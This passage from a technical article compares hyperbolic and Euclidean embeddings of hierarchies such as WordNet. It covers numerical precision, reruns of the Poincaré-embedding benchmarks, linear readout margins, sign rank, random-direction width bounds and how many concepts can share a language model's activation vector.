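|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits, common in language models) | 8 | 6.2 | 0 |
| float16 | 11 | 8.3 | 1 |
| float32 | 24 | 17.3 | 2 |
| float64 | 53 | 37.4 | 4 |

Storing all six levels takes 67 bits per coordinate. For a distortion of 1.1 it takes 370 bits, and 64-bit coordinates can't represent even the root's children, which are at a distance of 42.8 from the centre.

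For a version of WordNet with 74,374 nodes, De Sa and colleagues needed 495 bits per coordinate in two dimensions to guarantee a distortion of 2, and 2,877 bits to guarantee 1.1. They also proved that some trees need this much precision. If a tree has many long chains attached to its root, any embedding in the hyperbolic plane with a distortion of 1 + ε needs a number of bits proportional to the length of the chains, the logarithm of their number and 1/ε.

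Better coordinates can't entirely remove the need for more bits at greater distances. To represent distances up to R with a fixed error, a computer must distinguish enough points to cover a ball of radius R. In hyperbolic space the number of points grows exponentially with R, so the number of bits needed to identify each one grows in proportion to R. In Euclidean space it grows only with the logarithm of R. Good coordinates can still avoid wasting bits. *Numerically Accurate Hyperbolic Embeddings Using Tiling-Based Models* (Yu and De Sa, 2019) divides the space into tiles and uses integers to record which tile a point is in. This keeps the numerical error bounded everywhere, whereas in the standard coordinate systems it grows without limit away from the origin. The method also compressed embeddings to as little as 2% of their size in the Poincaré disk.

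Sarkar's embedding in the hyperbolic plane takes only 134 bits per concept, 67 for each of two coordinates. The Euclidean embedding of the same tree in 2,048 dimensions takes 32,768 bits, at 16 bits per coordinate. But a language model already has thousands of coordinates and stores each with low precision, whereas Sarkar's embedding needs two coordinates stored with very high precision.

Extra dimensions reduce the precision required, up to a point, because the children of a node can spread out over a sphere, with wider angles between them and shorter edges. De Sa and colleagues reduced the precision needed for WordNet to 32 bits per coordinate by using ten dimensions. They also showed that the benefit levels off once the number of dimensions passes roughly the logarithm of D, because many directions can't all be much more than 90° apart.

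The Pythagorean embedding has a hyperbolic version that shows what remains of the cost when dimensions are plentiful. In a hyperbolic triangle with a right angle, the sides obey cosh c = cosh a · cosh b. If every edge has length τ and its own perpendicular direction, two nodes that are m edges apart are therefore at a distance of

arcosh((cosh τ)ᵐ).

For very short edges, this distance is close to τ√m, as in the Euclidean version. For longer edges, it grows almost in proportion to m, as the tree distance does. With τ = 1.22, the distortion is at most 2 at any depth, and a leaf at depth 20 is 12.9 from the centre, compared with about 155 in Sarkar's plane. The distance still grows by about 0.6 per level, so deeper trees still need more precision, though less than in Sarkar's plane. This embedding also needs one dimension for each edge of the tree.

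Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most neural networks run, don't directly support numbers with hundreds of significant bits. In *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, Van Spengler and Mettes (2025) instead store each coordinate as a sum of several ordinary 64-bit numbers, each correcting the rounding error of the ones before it. Eight such numbers give at least 417 bits. Their method also uses an optimizer to spread each node's children as far apart as possible, which allows shorter edges.

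They tested this in ten dimensions on a family tree of mosses whose longest path has 30 edges. With single 64-bit numbers, the distortion was 9.42, the lowest of the methods they compared. About 100 bits were enough for decent results, and 417 bits reduced the distortion to 1.06. On a tree of lichens, whose edges vary widely in length, the distortion was still 3.30 with 417 bits.

### What training finds

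Sarkar's method requires the tree to be known in advance. Most machine-learning work instead trains the positions of the nodes. The most influential early example is *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (Nickel and Kiela, 2017), which trained positions for the nouns in WordNet so that each noun ended up near its hypernyms (the more general concepts above it) and away from other nouns. *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2018) reports that this data set has 82,114 nouns and 743,241 noun-hypernym pairs.

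Nickel and Kiela used mean average precision (MAP), which measures ranking. For each pair, it compares the hypernym's distance from the noun with the distances of all words that are not hypernyms of that noun. MAP is 100% if the hypernyms are always closer to the noun than those other words. With 200 dimensions, Nickel and Kiela reported 87% for hyperbolic embeddings and 16.8% for Euclidean ones.

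Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, repeated the experiment with the released code and got very different Euclidean results. The table shows MAP in percent.

| Dimensions | Euclidean, as reported in 2017 | Euclidean, rerun | Poincaré, as reported in 2017 | Poincaré, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 |
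| 10 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 85.5 | 89.1 |
| 50 | 14.0 | 88.9 | 86.0 | 89.3 |
| 100 | 16.2 | 91.7 | 85.7 | 89.2 |
| 200 | 16.8 | 92.2 | 87.0 | 89.3 |

The gap closes at about 50 dimensions, and beyond that the Euclidean embeddings are slightly better. Bansal and Benton suspect that the original study kept the Euclidean vectors inside a ball of radius 1, which the Poincaré disk requires but Euclidean space doesn't. When they added this restriction, MAP at 50 dimensions fell from 88.9% to 10.6%. At 100 dimensions, MAP was 11.2% with radius 1, 38.3% with radius 2 and 92.3% with radius 5. No two points in a ball of radius 1 can be more than 2 apart, which leaves little room to separate unrelated nouns. Nickel and Kiela have said that a form of regularization in use at the time hurt the Euclidean results, though they haven't confirmed which one.

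The 2025 survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, by Patil, Zhang and colleagues, still cites Nickel and Kiela as showing that two hyperbolic dimensions capture WordNet better than 200 Euclidean ones. The original comparison no longer supports that claim, because when Bansal and Benton reran it, 200-dimensional Euclidean embeddings scored higher than any of the Poincaré embeddings they trained.

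The hyperbolic advantage is large below 20 dimensions and has held up in later tests. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (2025) also found it at 16 dimensions, in a task where a search for a WordNet noun should return its more general concepts. Euclidean embeddings with standard training found 43.0% of these concepts. Hyperbolic embeddings found more, but had trouble doing well on both close and distant pairs. In the rerun, Euclidean embeddings may have failed at 20 dimensions partly because of how they were trained. The volume bound doesn't rule out a good Euclidean embedding there, and Bansal and Benton used the same training procedure throughout, with a learning rate they had tuned at 20 dimensions.

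Training in hyperbolic space also falls far short of what the space allows. Van Spengler and Mettes compared methods on a tree with three children per node and a longest path of 8 edges, using ten dimensions and 64-bit numbers. Their construction had a distortion of 1.07, compared with 169 for Nickel and Kiela's training method and 31.9 for a method trained specifically to reduce distortion. Van Spengler and Mettes say that more tuning would help the trained methods but wouldn't bring them close. The reweighted Euclidean embedding has a distortion of 2.2 on a deeper tree, given enough dimensions. So a badly trained hyperbolic embedding can be much worse than a good Euclidean one, even though the best hyperbolic embedding is better than both.

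One problem is that the training objective often has little to do with distortion. Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, observed that Nickel and Kiela's objective pushes most points onto the rim of the disk. *Hyperbolic Graph Neural Networks Under the Microscope* (2026) notes that networks that learn from graphs are usually trained to succeed at some task, not to preserve distances. *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (2024) criticizes earlier work for citing low distortion as its motivation and then neglecting what minimizing it would mean.

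### Hyperbolic models of images and language

Trained networks may not use the curvature at all. Several vision-language models represent images and their captions in a shared hyperbolic space, so that general concepts can lie near the centre and specific ones farther out. They also use Ganea and colleagues' idea of entailment cones. Each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre, and training penalizes the model when a more specific concept that falls under it lies outside the cone.

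*Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) examined seven released models from three such families, MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP. How much curvature affects a point depends on u = √c · ρ, where c is the strength of the curvature and ρ is the length of the point's vector. Distances differ from flat ones by 10% at u = 0.84. The largest u for images was 0.37, where the difference is about 2%, and a typical value was 0.2. In two of the models, the median ratio of hyperbolic to straight-line distance was between 0.998 and 0.999.

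A value of 0.37 puts a point about 0.36 from the centre in the units of the Poincaré disk. An edge in Sarkar's plane has to be 3.9 long to leave room for ten children. Even the version with perpendicular edges needs edges of 1.22 for a distortion of 2, and at lengths well below 1 it behaves like the Euclidean Pythagorean embedding. At this scale, hyperbolic space gives the models almost no advantage over flat space.

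Kim and colleagues traced part of the problem to the cones. Reducing the curvature widens every cone, so a model can lower the penalty without learning which concept is more general. The cones in the trained models were at or near their maximum width. This can't be the whole explanation, because the curvature also shrank in models trained without the penalty. Removing the lower limit on curvature also left the models nearly flat.

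The models may still have some hierarchy. Kim and colleagues found weak signs of order within single branches, and their test of whether specific concepts lie farther out than their parents could reliably detect only effects of at least about 13.5 percentage points. The models also do well on ordinary benchmarks, but that isn't evidence that the curvature is responsible.

Patil and colleagues divide hyperbolic language models into four groups: models that move between flat and hyperbolic space as they compute, existing models that gain hyperbolic parts during fine-tuning, models that compute entirely in hyperbolic space, and hyperbolic versions of state-space models, an alternative to transformers. They report gains from hyperbolic word vectors in predicting whether one word entails another, and from hyperbolic recurrent networks in judging whether one sentence follows from another. They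 also describe numerical overflow and underflow during training when points move too far out, and they call for standardized evaluation.

One of the more controlled comparisons uses genetic sequences instead of natural language. In *HyperHELM*, van Spengler, Moskalev and colleagues (2025) trained a model on messenger RNA, whose "words" are 64 codons, most of which stand for an amino acid in a protein. They kept an ordinary Euclidean network and replaced only its last stage with one that compares each output with fixed hyperbolic positions for the codons. These positions come from van Spengler and Mettes's tree construction. The model beat Euclidean ones on 9 of 10 tasks predicting properties of the sequences, by 10% on average.

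This is good evidence that a hyperbolic output stage can help when the hierarchy is small and known in advance. It is weaker evidence that the curvature itself was responsible, because the new stage also gave the classifier a ready-made layout of the hierarchy. A tree with 64 codons as leaves would also fit easily into a Euclidean space of the width that language models use.

### The same numbers, measured differently

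A hyperbolic embedding in d dimensions is, in the end, a list of d ordinary numbers for each concept, which a Euclidean activation vector of the same width can store. The reverse is also true. De Sa and colleagues describe a coordinate system in which every list x of d numbers, of any size, is a point of hyperbolic space. One computes an extra number x₀ = √(1 + ‖x‖²) for each point, and the distance between x and y is

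arcosh(x₀y₀ − x·y).

An activation vector with 2,048 coordinates is also a point in 2,048-dimensional hyperbolic space if we measure distances with the hyperbolic formula. This formula lets a few very precise coordinates encode the distances in a large tree, but it doesn't add any vectors that Euclidean space lacks.

Formulas other than hyperbolic distance can also represent a hierarchy in few dimensions. *Graph Embedding with Shifted Inner Product Similarity and Its Improved Approximation Capability* (2018) gives each noun an ordinary vector and one extra number, and computes the similarity of two nouns as the inner product of their vectors plus their two extra numbers. On the 4,027 WordNet nouns below "animal", this method reconstructed the hierarchy better than Poincaré embeddings in 2 and 20 dimensions, and about as well in 5 and 10.

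Even the formula for distance makes no difference to linear readouts. Dividing x by x₀ gives a point k = x/x₀ inside the unit ball, and these points form the Klein model of hyperbolic space. In the coordinates (x₀, x), a hyperbolic half-space is the set of points where a₀x₀ + a·x > 0, for some fixed a₀ and a. Since x₀ is always positive, dividing by it gives the equivalent condition a₀ + a·k > 0. This is a linear readout of k with a threshold, so a hyperbolic half-space is the part of an ordinary ball on one side of a flat cut.

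In Sarkar's construction, each concept has a hyperbolic line that separates it and its descendants from the rest of the tree. In the Klein model, all these lines are straight. Two Euclidean coordinates are therefore enough for a linear readout of every concept in a tree of any size, provided that each text is about a single node and the coordinates are exact.

However, the cuts are extremely fine, because the Klein model crowds points towards the rim even more than the Poincaré disk does. For the tree with b = 10, h = 6 and edges of length 7.8, the line that isolates a leaf cuts off a sliver of the disk less than 10⁻²⁵ deep. The leaf lies inside this sliver, so its readout margin is even smaller.

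## Can a linear readout recover every concept in a deep tree?

In the Klein model, two coordinates are enough to read every concept in a tree. This doesn't depend on hyperbolic geometry, because two coordinates are also enough on an ordinary circle, which gives larger margins. From here on, we assume that each text has one specific topic, so its active concepts are those on a single path from the root to a leaf.

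### Two dimensions at any depth

Depth-first order lists the leaves of a tree one branch at a time, which gives dog, cat, owl, duck for the seven-node tree. If the n leaves are placed in this order at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, the leaves under any one concept form an arc, because they are consecutive in the list. A single straight line separates this arc from the rest of the circle, and that line is a linear readout with a threshold. The four leaves of the small tree form a square, in which one line separates dog and cat from owl and duck, and four other lines each cut off a corner. The same construction works for a tree with a depth of 20 or 2,000, so dimension alone does not limit how many concepts linear readouts can recover.

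A text about mammals in general corresponds to an internal node of the tree rather than a leaf. We can include such texts by putting every node on the circle, each directly before its descendants.

Gokhale, Indyk and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies*, prove an equivalent result with a parabola in place of the circle. A depth-first walk enters each node u at some step sᵤ and leaves it for the last time at a later step fᵤ. Node v lies below u exactly when sᵥ falls between sᵤ and fᵤ, which makes the product (fᵤ − sᵥ)(sᵥ − sᵤ) positive. Multiplied out, the product is

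(sᵤ + fᵤ)sᵥ − sᵥ² − sᵤfᵤ.

For a fixed concept u, this is a linear readout of the two numbers sᵥ and sᵥ², with the probe (sᵤ + fᵤ, −1) and the threshold sᵤfᵤ. In the seven-node tree, the walk enters mammal at step 2 and leaves it at step 7. It enters dog at step 3 and owl at step 9, so the product is 4 for dog and −14 for owl. Gokhale and colleagues count the threshold as a third dimension and show that two dimensions without a threshold are too few, even for a root with a moderate number of leaves.

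Sign rank underlies both constructions. It is defined for a table with a row for each concept and a column for each possible topic, where an entry is +1 if the topic falls under the concept and −1 otherwise. The sign rank is the smallest rank of any real-valued table with the same pattern of signs. A table of rank r is a table of inner products between vectors with r coordinates, so the sign rank is the smallest width at which readouts without a threshold can work. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that thresholds reduce this width by at most one.

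Sign rank is hard to compute, but Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl found a simple upper limit in 1985, which *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) restates for databases of linked facts. For any fixed order of the columns, a row whose sign changes c times matches the signs of a polynomial that crosses zero c times, and such a polynomial needs only c + 1 coefficients. In depth-first order, a concept's row changes sign at most twice, where its descendants begin and where they end, so three coefficients are enough for any tree.

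Hierarchies in which concepts have several parents can need far more dimensions. Gokhale and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number needed grows in proportion to the number of concepts, because there are more such hierarchies than lower-dimensional vectors can represent. WordNet is far from this worst case. Its treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree, is at most 37 (a tree has treewidth 1), and an embedding in 152 dimensions retrieved every ancestor of each of its 82,000 nouns. That construction repeatedly adds coordinates large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones, so it does not prevent the margin from shrinking.

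### How fine the cuts are

The margin on the circle is easy to work out. Take a concept with w leaves and a probe of length 1 that points at the middle of its arc. The outermost leaves of the arc are at an angle of (w − 1)π/n from the probe, and the nearest leaves outside it are at (w + 1)π/n. The readings are the cosines of these angles, and the best threshold is halfway between them. The margin is half the difference:

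½[cos((w − 1)π/n) − cos((w + 1)π/n)] = sin(wπ/n) · sin(π/n).

With eight leaves, the margin is 0.15 for a single leaf and 0.38 for a concept that covers half the tree. With a million leaves, the margin for a single leaf is about 10⁻¹¹. More general concepts have larger margins, but they are still too small to help. A concept that covers 100,000 leaves has a margin of about 10⁻⁶.

Rounding coordinates to bfloat16 can move a point on the circle by almost 0.003. Leaf margins are safely larger than this only for trees with fewer than about 60 leaves. A million leaves would need coordinates of about 37 bits. That is still far fewer bits than the hyperbolic construction needs, because the circle does not have to preserve distances in the tree.

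Weller and colleagues write that constructions based on sign rank need infinite precision in general. For any particular tree, the required precision is finite and grows only with the logarithm of the number of leaves. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) covers the general case, in which each input can activate any k of n concepts, and guarantees a margin of (2n)⁻²ᵏ(2k)^(−1/4) in 2k + 1 dimensions. For six active concepts out of 1.1 million, that means 13 dimensions and a margin of about 10⁻⁷⁶. The circle has a margin of 10⁻¹¹ in two dimensions, which shows how much easier a tree is to represent than an arbitrary collection of sets.

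### Wide enough for a usable margin

Larger margins need more dimensions. The Pythagorean embedding gives perfect readings but uses one dimension per concept. Random directions fit far more concepts into the same width, and a short calculation gives the number of dimensions they need.

1. Leave out the root, which is active in every text. Give every other concept a direction with d coordinates, each of which is +1/√d or −1/√d according to a coin toss. Every direction then has length exactly 1.
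2. Represent a text by the sum x of the h directions on its path.
3. Read each concept by taking the inner product of x with the concept's own direction. An active concept contributes 1 to its own reading, and the rest is interference. The inner product of two different directions is a sum of d random signs, each divided by d. The interference adds up at most h such products, so its standard deviation is at most √(h/d).
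4. Set the threshold at 1/2. A reading is wrong only if the interference reaches 1/2 in the wrong direction. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent random terms, the chance of this is at most e^(−d/(8h)).
5. There are n paths and slightly more than n concepts, so about n² readings could go wrong. The expected number of wrong readings falls below 1 when n²e^(−d/(8h)) < 1, or

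d > 16 h ln n.

Some outcome of the coin tosses then gives no wrong readings. Texts about general concepts barely change the result, because their paths are shorter and increase the number of paths by only about 11% when b = 10.

The factor h comes from the linear readout, and a different kind of decoder avoids it. Suppose each of the n leaves gets an independent random direction, regardless of the tree. The decoder picks the stored direction nearest to x and looks up that leaf's ancestors in a table. The inner product of two random directions exceeds 1/2 with probability at most e^(−d/8), and there are about n²/2 pairs, so 16 ln n dimensions are enough to keep all the inner products below 1/2. Any two leaves are then at least 1 apart, so the decoder still picks the right leaf if the error in x has length up to 1/2.

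| Depth h (b = 10) | Leaves n | Leaf margin on the circle | Width for the nearest-neighbour decoder | Width for linear readouts of all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10³ | 10⁻⁵ | 111 | 332 |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ | 221 | 1,326 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 368 | 3,684 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10⁻³⁹ | 737 | 14,737 |

In the nearest-neighbour scheme, single leaves still have linear readouts, but general concepts don't. The 100,000 leaves under a top-level concept are scattered at random among the other 900,000, and in 221 dimensions there is almost no chance that a hyperplane separates the two groups. The sum of directions solves this by giving all leaves under a concept a shared component, but it also increases interference.

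By this estimate, a width of 2,048 is enough for a tree of depth 7 with ten million leaves, and a width of 4,096 is enough for a tree of depth 10 with ten billion leaves. For a fixed branching factor, ln n is proportional to the depth, so the required width grows with the square of the depth.

At the widths in the last column, the threshold is many standard deviations from the typical reading (7.4 for depth 6), but the calculation guarantees only that the worst reading is on the correct side. Guaranteeing a margin requires more width. For the tree with a million leaves and a width of 4,096, the same calculation limits the interference to 0.29, so readings are at least 0.71 for active concepts and at most 0.29 for inactive ones. If we scale all the vectors by one factor so that the longest has length 1, the margin is at least 0.07 for every concept. Doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096 therefore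 gives this tree a margin easily large enough for 16-bit numbers.

### What depth costs at any width

More width can't raise the margin indefinitely. If all directions are exactly perpendicular, a text's vector has length √h before scaling, where h is the depth of the tree. After the vector is scaled to length 1, the readout is 1/√h for an active concept and 0 for an inactive one, so the margin is 1/(2√h). This is 0.20 for a depth of 6 and 0.11 for a depth of 20.

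No other arrangement does much better. The proof adapts an argument about the perceptron, an early learning algorithm. Suppose that all vectors and probes have length 1, and that every active concept reads at least m and every inactive one at most −m. Walk down the tree from the root and keep a running total w, which starts at zero. At each node, pick two of the children, L and R, and look at the inner product of w with L's probe. If it is zero or negative, go to L and add L's probe to w. If it is positive, go to R and subtract L's probe from w. The vector added at each step never points the same way as w, so the squared length of w grows by at most 1 per step and is at most h at the end. Now take the text vector x for the leaf where the walk ends. Each of the h vectors in the total has an inner product of at least m with x, so w·x is at least hm. Since x has length 1, w·x can't exceed the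 length of w, which is at most √h. Therefore

m ≤ 1/√h.

Allowing thresholds other than zero raises the upper bound on the margin to 2/√h. Perpendicular directions therefore give a margin within a factor of four of the best possible at any width. Making a tree four times as deep only halves the margin.

### Theory and experiments on retrieval

Researchers who work on search engines study almost the same problem. The engine turns each query and document into a vector and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest inner products with the query's vector. When the task is to find a noun's more general concepts, the query's vector corresponds to the activation vector, and the document vectors correspond to the probes.

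*Hierarchical Retrieval* uses the construction with random directions, apart from some scaling, and proves that a width of order s·log n is enough when no query has more than s matching documents. In a regular tree, s is the number of levels, so this width grows with depth and size in the same way as the estimate of 16h ln n. The constants in the published proof are so loose that the tree with a million leaves would require more than a billion dimensions, instead of about 1,300.

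Random directions work well in practice at moderate widths. In a comparison by Gokhale and colleagues on WordNet, they retrieved 50.9% of the matching concepts in 128 dimensions, 99.2% in 512 and practically all in 1,024. *Hierarchical Retrieval* found that, on binary trees with up to ten levels, the smallest width that gave more than 95% recall grew with roughly the 2.3rd power of the number of levels, while the theory predicts the square.

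It is a separate question whether h log n dimensions are necessary. Weller and colleagues give a lower bound by comparing volumes, as in the bound on distances in a few dimensions. If two texts differ in some concept, a readout with margin m keeps their vectors at least 2m apart, so at most (1 + 1/m)ᵈ of them fit in d dimensions. They apply this to a search engine that must be able to return *every* set of k documents. For sets of ten out of a million documents and a margin of 0.1, the search engine needs at least 52 dimensions. A tree with a million leaves has only a million paths, so at the same margin the argument gives a lower bound of just 6 dimensions.

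Bangachev and colleagues settle the case where all sets of k concepts can occur. The best margin is then about 1/(2√k), and a width of order k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin of that order. Their upper bound on the width, of order k log n, holds for any collection of sets of k concepts, so it covers the paths of a tree with k = h. The lower bound requires that all the sets can occur, so it does not apply to a tree. For the tree with a million leaves, this leaves a wide gap between 6 dimensions and the thousand or more that random directions use.

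In *Hierarchical Retrieval*, trained vectors reached the 95% target with far fewer dimensions than the random construction throughout, which suggests that the true requirement is well below what that construction uses. For a tree with four levels and five children per node, which has 155 concepts below the root, three dimensions were enough for 97% recall. This test is easier than the one in the calculation because it allows some errors and ranks the concepts for each query instead of applying a fixed threshold to each one.

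In the same experiments, standard training was worst at recovering the most distant concepts. With 64 dimensions on WordNet, recall was 100% for the noun itself, 93.9% for concepts one level up and only 19.4% for concepts eight levels up. For "cat", the model returned "wildcat", "domestic cat" and "canine" instead of "chordate", "animal" and "organism". Further training on only distant pairs, still with 64 dimensions, raised recall at eight levels to 75.7% and overall recall from 71.4% to 92.3%, so most of the misses came from the training rather than from a lack of capacity.

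The choice of training objective can have a similar effect. Weller and colleagues optimized vectors directly so that every pair of documents would be the top result for some query. They used the InfoNCE objective, in which documents compete with one another for each query, and needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents. Yet 5 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, by the result on sign rank. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid objective, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question, and found solutions close to 5 dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. A training failure at some width is therefore weak evidence that the width is too small.

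### An exponential penalty for Euclidean space?

Rawal and Vishwanath (2026) are much more pessimistic about Euclidean vectors. In *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning*, they argue that the number of examples needed to learn a hierarchy from Euclidean vectors grows exponentially with its depth, while hyperbolic vectors avoid this growth. They also argue that vectors with d coordinates, whether Euclidean, hyperbolic or of any other kind, capture only about d of the distinctions in a tree.

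The first argument is about volume. Suppose that the vectors for all leaves of a regular tree lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius B. Divide the ball into small cubes. The tree has b^(h/2) subtrees that start halfway down, and if there are fewer cubes than subtrees, some cube contains leaves from two different ones. These two leaves are at least h edges apart in the tree, yet their vectors are close together. For a perfectly regular tree, the collision lemma of Rawal and Vishwanath puts the distance between them at no more than

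cB / b^(h/(2d)).

If the two branches that contain these leaves are labelled +1 and −1, the labelling is smooth on the tree, because leaves with different labels are far apart in it. But a function of the vectors that gets both leaves roughly right has to change by at least 1 over the short distance between their vectors. Its Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope it has anywhere, must therefore be at least of order b^(h/(2d))/B, which grows exponentially with the depth for a fixed width. Rawal and Vishwanath point out that common training methods keep slopes small, and derive the exponential number of examples from this conflict.

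The width d is in the denominator of the exponent, so the factor b^(h/(2d)) is much smaller at the widths of language models than in low dimensions. With b = 10 and h = 20, it is 100,000 for two dimensions and 1.006 for 4,096.

The constant c weakens the result further. Rawal and Vishwanath describe it as an absolute constant, but in their proof it depends on the width. A cube in d dimensions has a diagonal √d times as long as its side, so covering the ball with cubes of a given diagonal makes c at least 2√d, which is 128 for d = 4,096. At that width, the lemma guarantees two leaves within about 127B of each other, but any two points in a ball of radius B are already within 2B of each other. For this tree, the lemma stops improving on that 2B bound at around 15 dimensions.

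At a width of 4,096, the random directions leave a gap of 0.42 between active and inactive readings for every concept in the tree with a million leaves. A function with a slope of 2.4 is enough to turn these readings into 0 and 1, and the vectors have length at most 2.8, so neither the slope nor the length is close to exponential.

The comparison with hyperbolic space also depends on the limit on slopes. To show that few examples are enough in hyperbolic space, Rawal and Vishwanath use a learner that groups the examples at each level by branch and picks the branch with the most positive labels. This learner uses only the leaf each example comes from, so it would do equally well with Euclidean vectors, as long as no two leaves share a vector.

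### Counting distinctions by squared error

Rawal and Vishwanath's second argument, which involves no geometry, starts from a set of basic contrasts, each comparing the branches below one node. In the seven-node tree, with the leaves in the order dog, cat, owl, duck, the contrasts are mammal against bird (½, ½, −½, −½), dog against cat (1/√2, −1/√2, 0, 0) and owl against duck (0, 0, 1/√2, −1/√2). They are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 such contrasts.

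A linear readout assigns a number to each of the n leaves. With d coordinates, all the lists of n numbers that linear readouts can produce lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. Since the contrasts are perpendicular, the squared lengths of their projections onto this subspace add up to at most d, so on average the subspace captures no more than d/(n − 1) of a contrast's squared length. For a million leaves and a width of 4,096, that is 0.4%. Approximating most contrasts closely would require a width close to the number of leaves.

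The proof is correct, and it is compatible with the circle, where every concept can be read from two dimensions, because the two results measure error differently. The theorem sums squared errors over all leaves, and a contrast near the bottom of a large tree is zero on almost all of them. To approximate that contrast well, a readout has to be very close to zero on nearly a million leaves at once. A readout with a threshold only needs its values on those leaves to be below the threshold.

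With the random directions at a width of 1,326, the probe for a single leaf reads about 1 on that leaf, and its interference on the other leaves has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The squared interference adds up to about 4,500 over a million leaves, compared with a signal of 1, so the readout's squared error is thousands of times that of a readout that always gives zero. Yet with a threshold of 1/2, the same readout makes no mistakes. The rank theorem therefore allows the number of thresholded readouts to grow exponentially with the width, even though the number of contrasts that fit closely in squared error grows only in proportion to the width.

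Rawal and Vishwanath add that the limit also applies to later, nonlinear layers of a network, because these layers receive the data only through the d coordinates. This doesn't follow. A nonlinear function of the coordinates can produce lists of values outside the subspace, and a single coordinate is enough to show it. Number the leaves dog 1, cat 2, owl 3 and duck 4. The linear readouts of this number are multiples of (1, 2, 3, 4), and none of them picks out the mammals. But a network with ReLUs can do so, because the function

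ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(z − 2) + ReLU(z − 3)

is 1 for dog and cat and 0 for owl and duck. In a tree of any size, the leaves under a concept have consecutive numbers in depth-first order, so four ReLU units can detect any one concept from a single coordinate. More generally, as long as every leaf has a different number, a nonlinear function can match any set of labels. What it can't do in one dimension is combine a small range of values with gentle slopes. If the numbers for a million leaves have to fit between 0 and 1, the function that detects a single leaf needs a slope of about a million.

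## How many branches can be active at once?

One sentence can mention a terrier, an owl, a hospital and the city of Lyon. In the linear picture, the sentence's activation vector is the sum of the directions for these concepts and all their ancestors in the hierarchy. The estimate of 16h ln n dimensions applies to text with a single topic, where only the h concepts on one path are active. With t topics on separate branches, k = th concepts are active, and they all interfere with every readout.

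### Any combination of k concepts

Garg and colleagues study the most demanding version of this problem. Any k of m features can be active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and a fixed probe for each feature must return its strength to within an error ε. For a fixed ε, they prove that a width of order k² log m is enough and that one of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary.

The proof that k² log m is enough uses the same kind of random directions as the single-path estimate. The inner product of two such directions is larger than μ, in either direction, with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so if d > 4 ln m/μ², some draw keeps every overlap below μ. Each direction then serves as its own probe. The k active features change any reading by at most kμ, which stays below ε if μ = ε/k. For yes-or-no features and a threshold of 1/2, we can set ε = 1/2,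 and the condition becomes

d > 16k² ln m.

With a million features and a width of 4,096, this guarantees correct readings only when at most four concepts are active (k = 4), fewer than the six on a single path through a six-level tree. Covering every set of six concepts would require a width of about 8,000, six times the width needed to cover only the tree's paths.

The lower bound is harder to prove. Showing that some feature directions must overlap isn't enough, because well-chosen probes can still read overlapping features. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all feature directions point almost the same way as each other, and so do all the probes, yet every reading is accurate. They add one large vector to every feature direction and a second large vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe.

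Their proof therefore looks at the table of all products pᵢ·vⱼ between probes and directions. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank is at most d. The argument has four steps:

1. A lemma that Noga Alon published in 2003 limits how closely a table of low rank can resemble the identity matrix. If a table with r rows has 1s on the diagonal and all its other entries are smaller than δ, its rank is at least of order log r/(δ² log(1/δ)).
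2. Set δ = ε/k and r = m/(4k + 1), and suppose that d is smaller than the lemma allows. Any r features pick out a smaller table whose rank is still at most d. So every group of r features contains a pair in which one feature changes the other's reading by more than ε/k.
3. Draw a line between the two features of every such pair. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of lines for which no group of r features is free of them, and here that number is at least m²/(2r) − m/2. This is 2k lines per feature, so there is a probe that at least 2k features disturb by more than ε/k each.
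4. At least k of these features push the reading in the same direction. A text that contains exactly those k features changes the reading by more than ε, so the width is too small.

For k below √m, the same lower bound holds when features are either present or absent and each reading only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU after the probe doesn't help, because an increasing function can't change the order of the readings.

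Garg and colleagues' lower bound is compatible with Bangachev and colleagues' result that a width of order k log m is enough for linear readouts of any k concepts, even with a good margin. Bangachev and colleagues' construction can give each combination of concepts its own vector, while Garg and colleagues require the vector to be the sum of its features' directions. A network's layers can do more than add up directions, so the lower bound doesn't apply to every vector a network could compute.

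The square also disappears if we drop the other requirement, linear readout. Classical results on compressed sensing show that a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover every combination of k features from a sum of their directions. Basis pursuit is one decoder that achieves this. Among the feature strengths that reproduce the activation vector exactly, it finds those with the smallest total absolute value.

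### A typical text

The worst case is a text whose concepts all overlap with one probe in the same direction. With a million random directions at a width of 4,096, the overlaps with a given probe have a standard deviation of 1/64. The 37 largest are about 4.2 standard deviations each, so those concepts would add about 2.4 to the reading, and eight of them would push it past 1/2. For 37 concepts chosen without regard to the probe, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √37/64, or 0.095.

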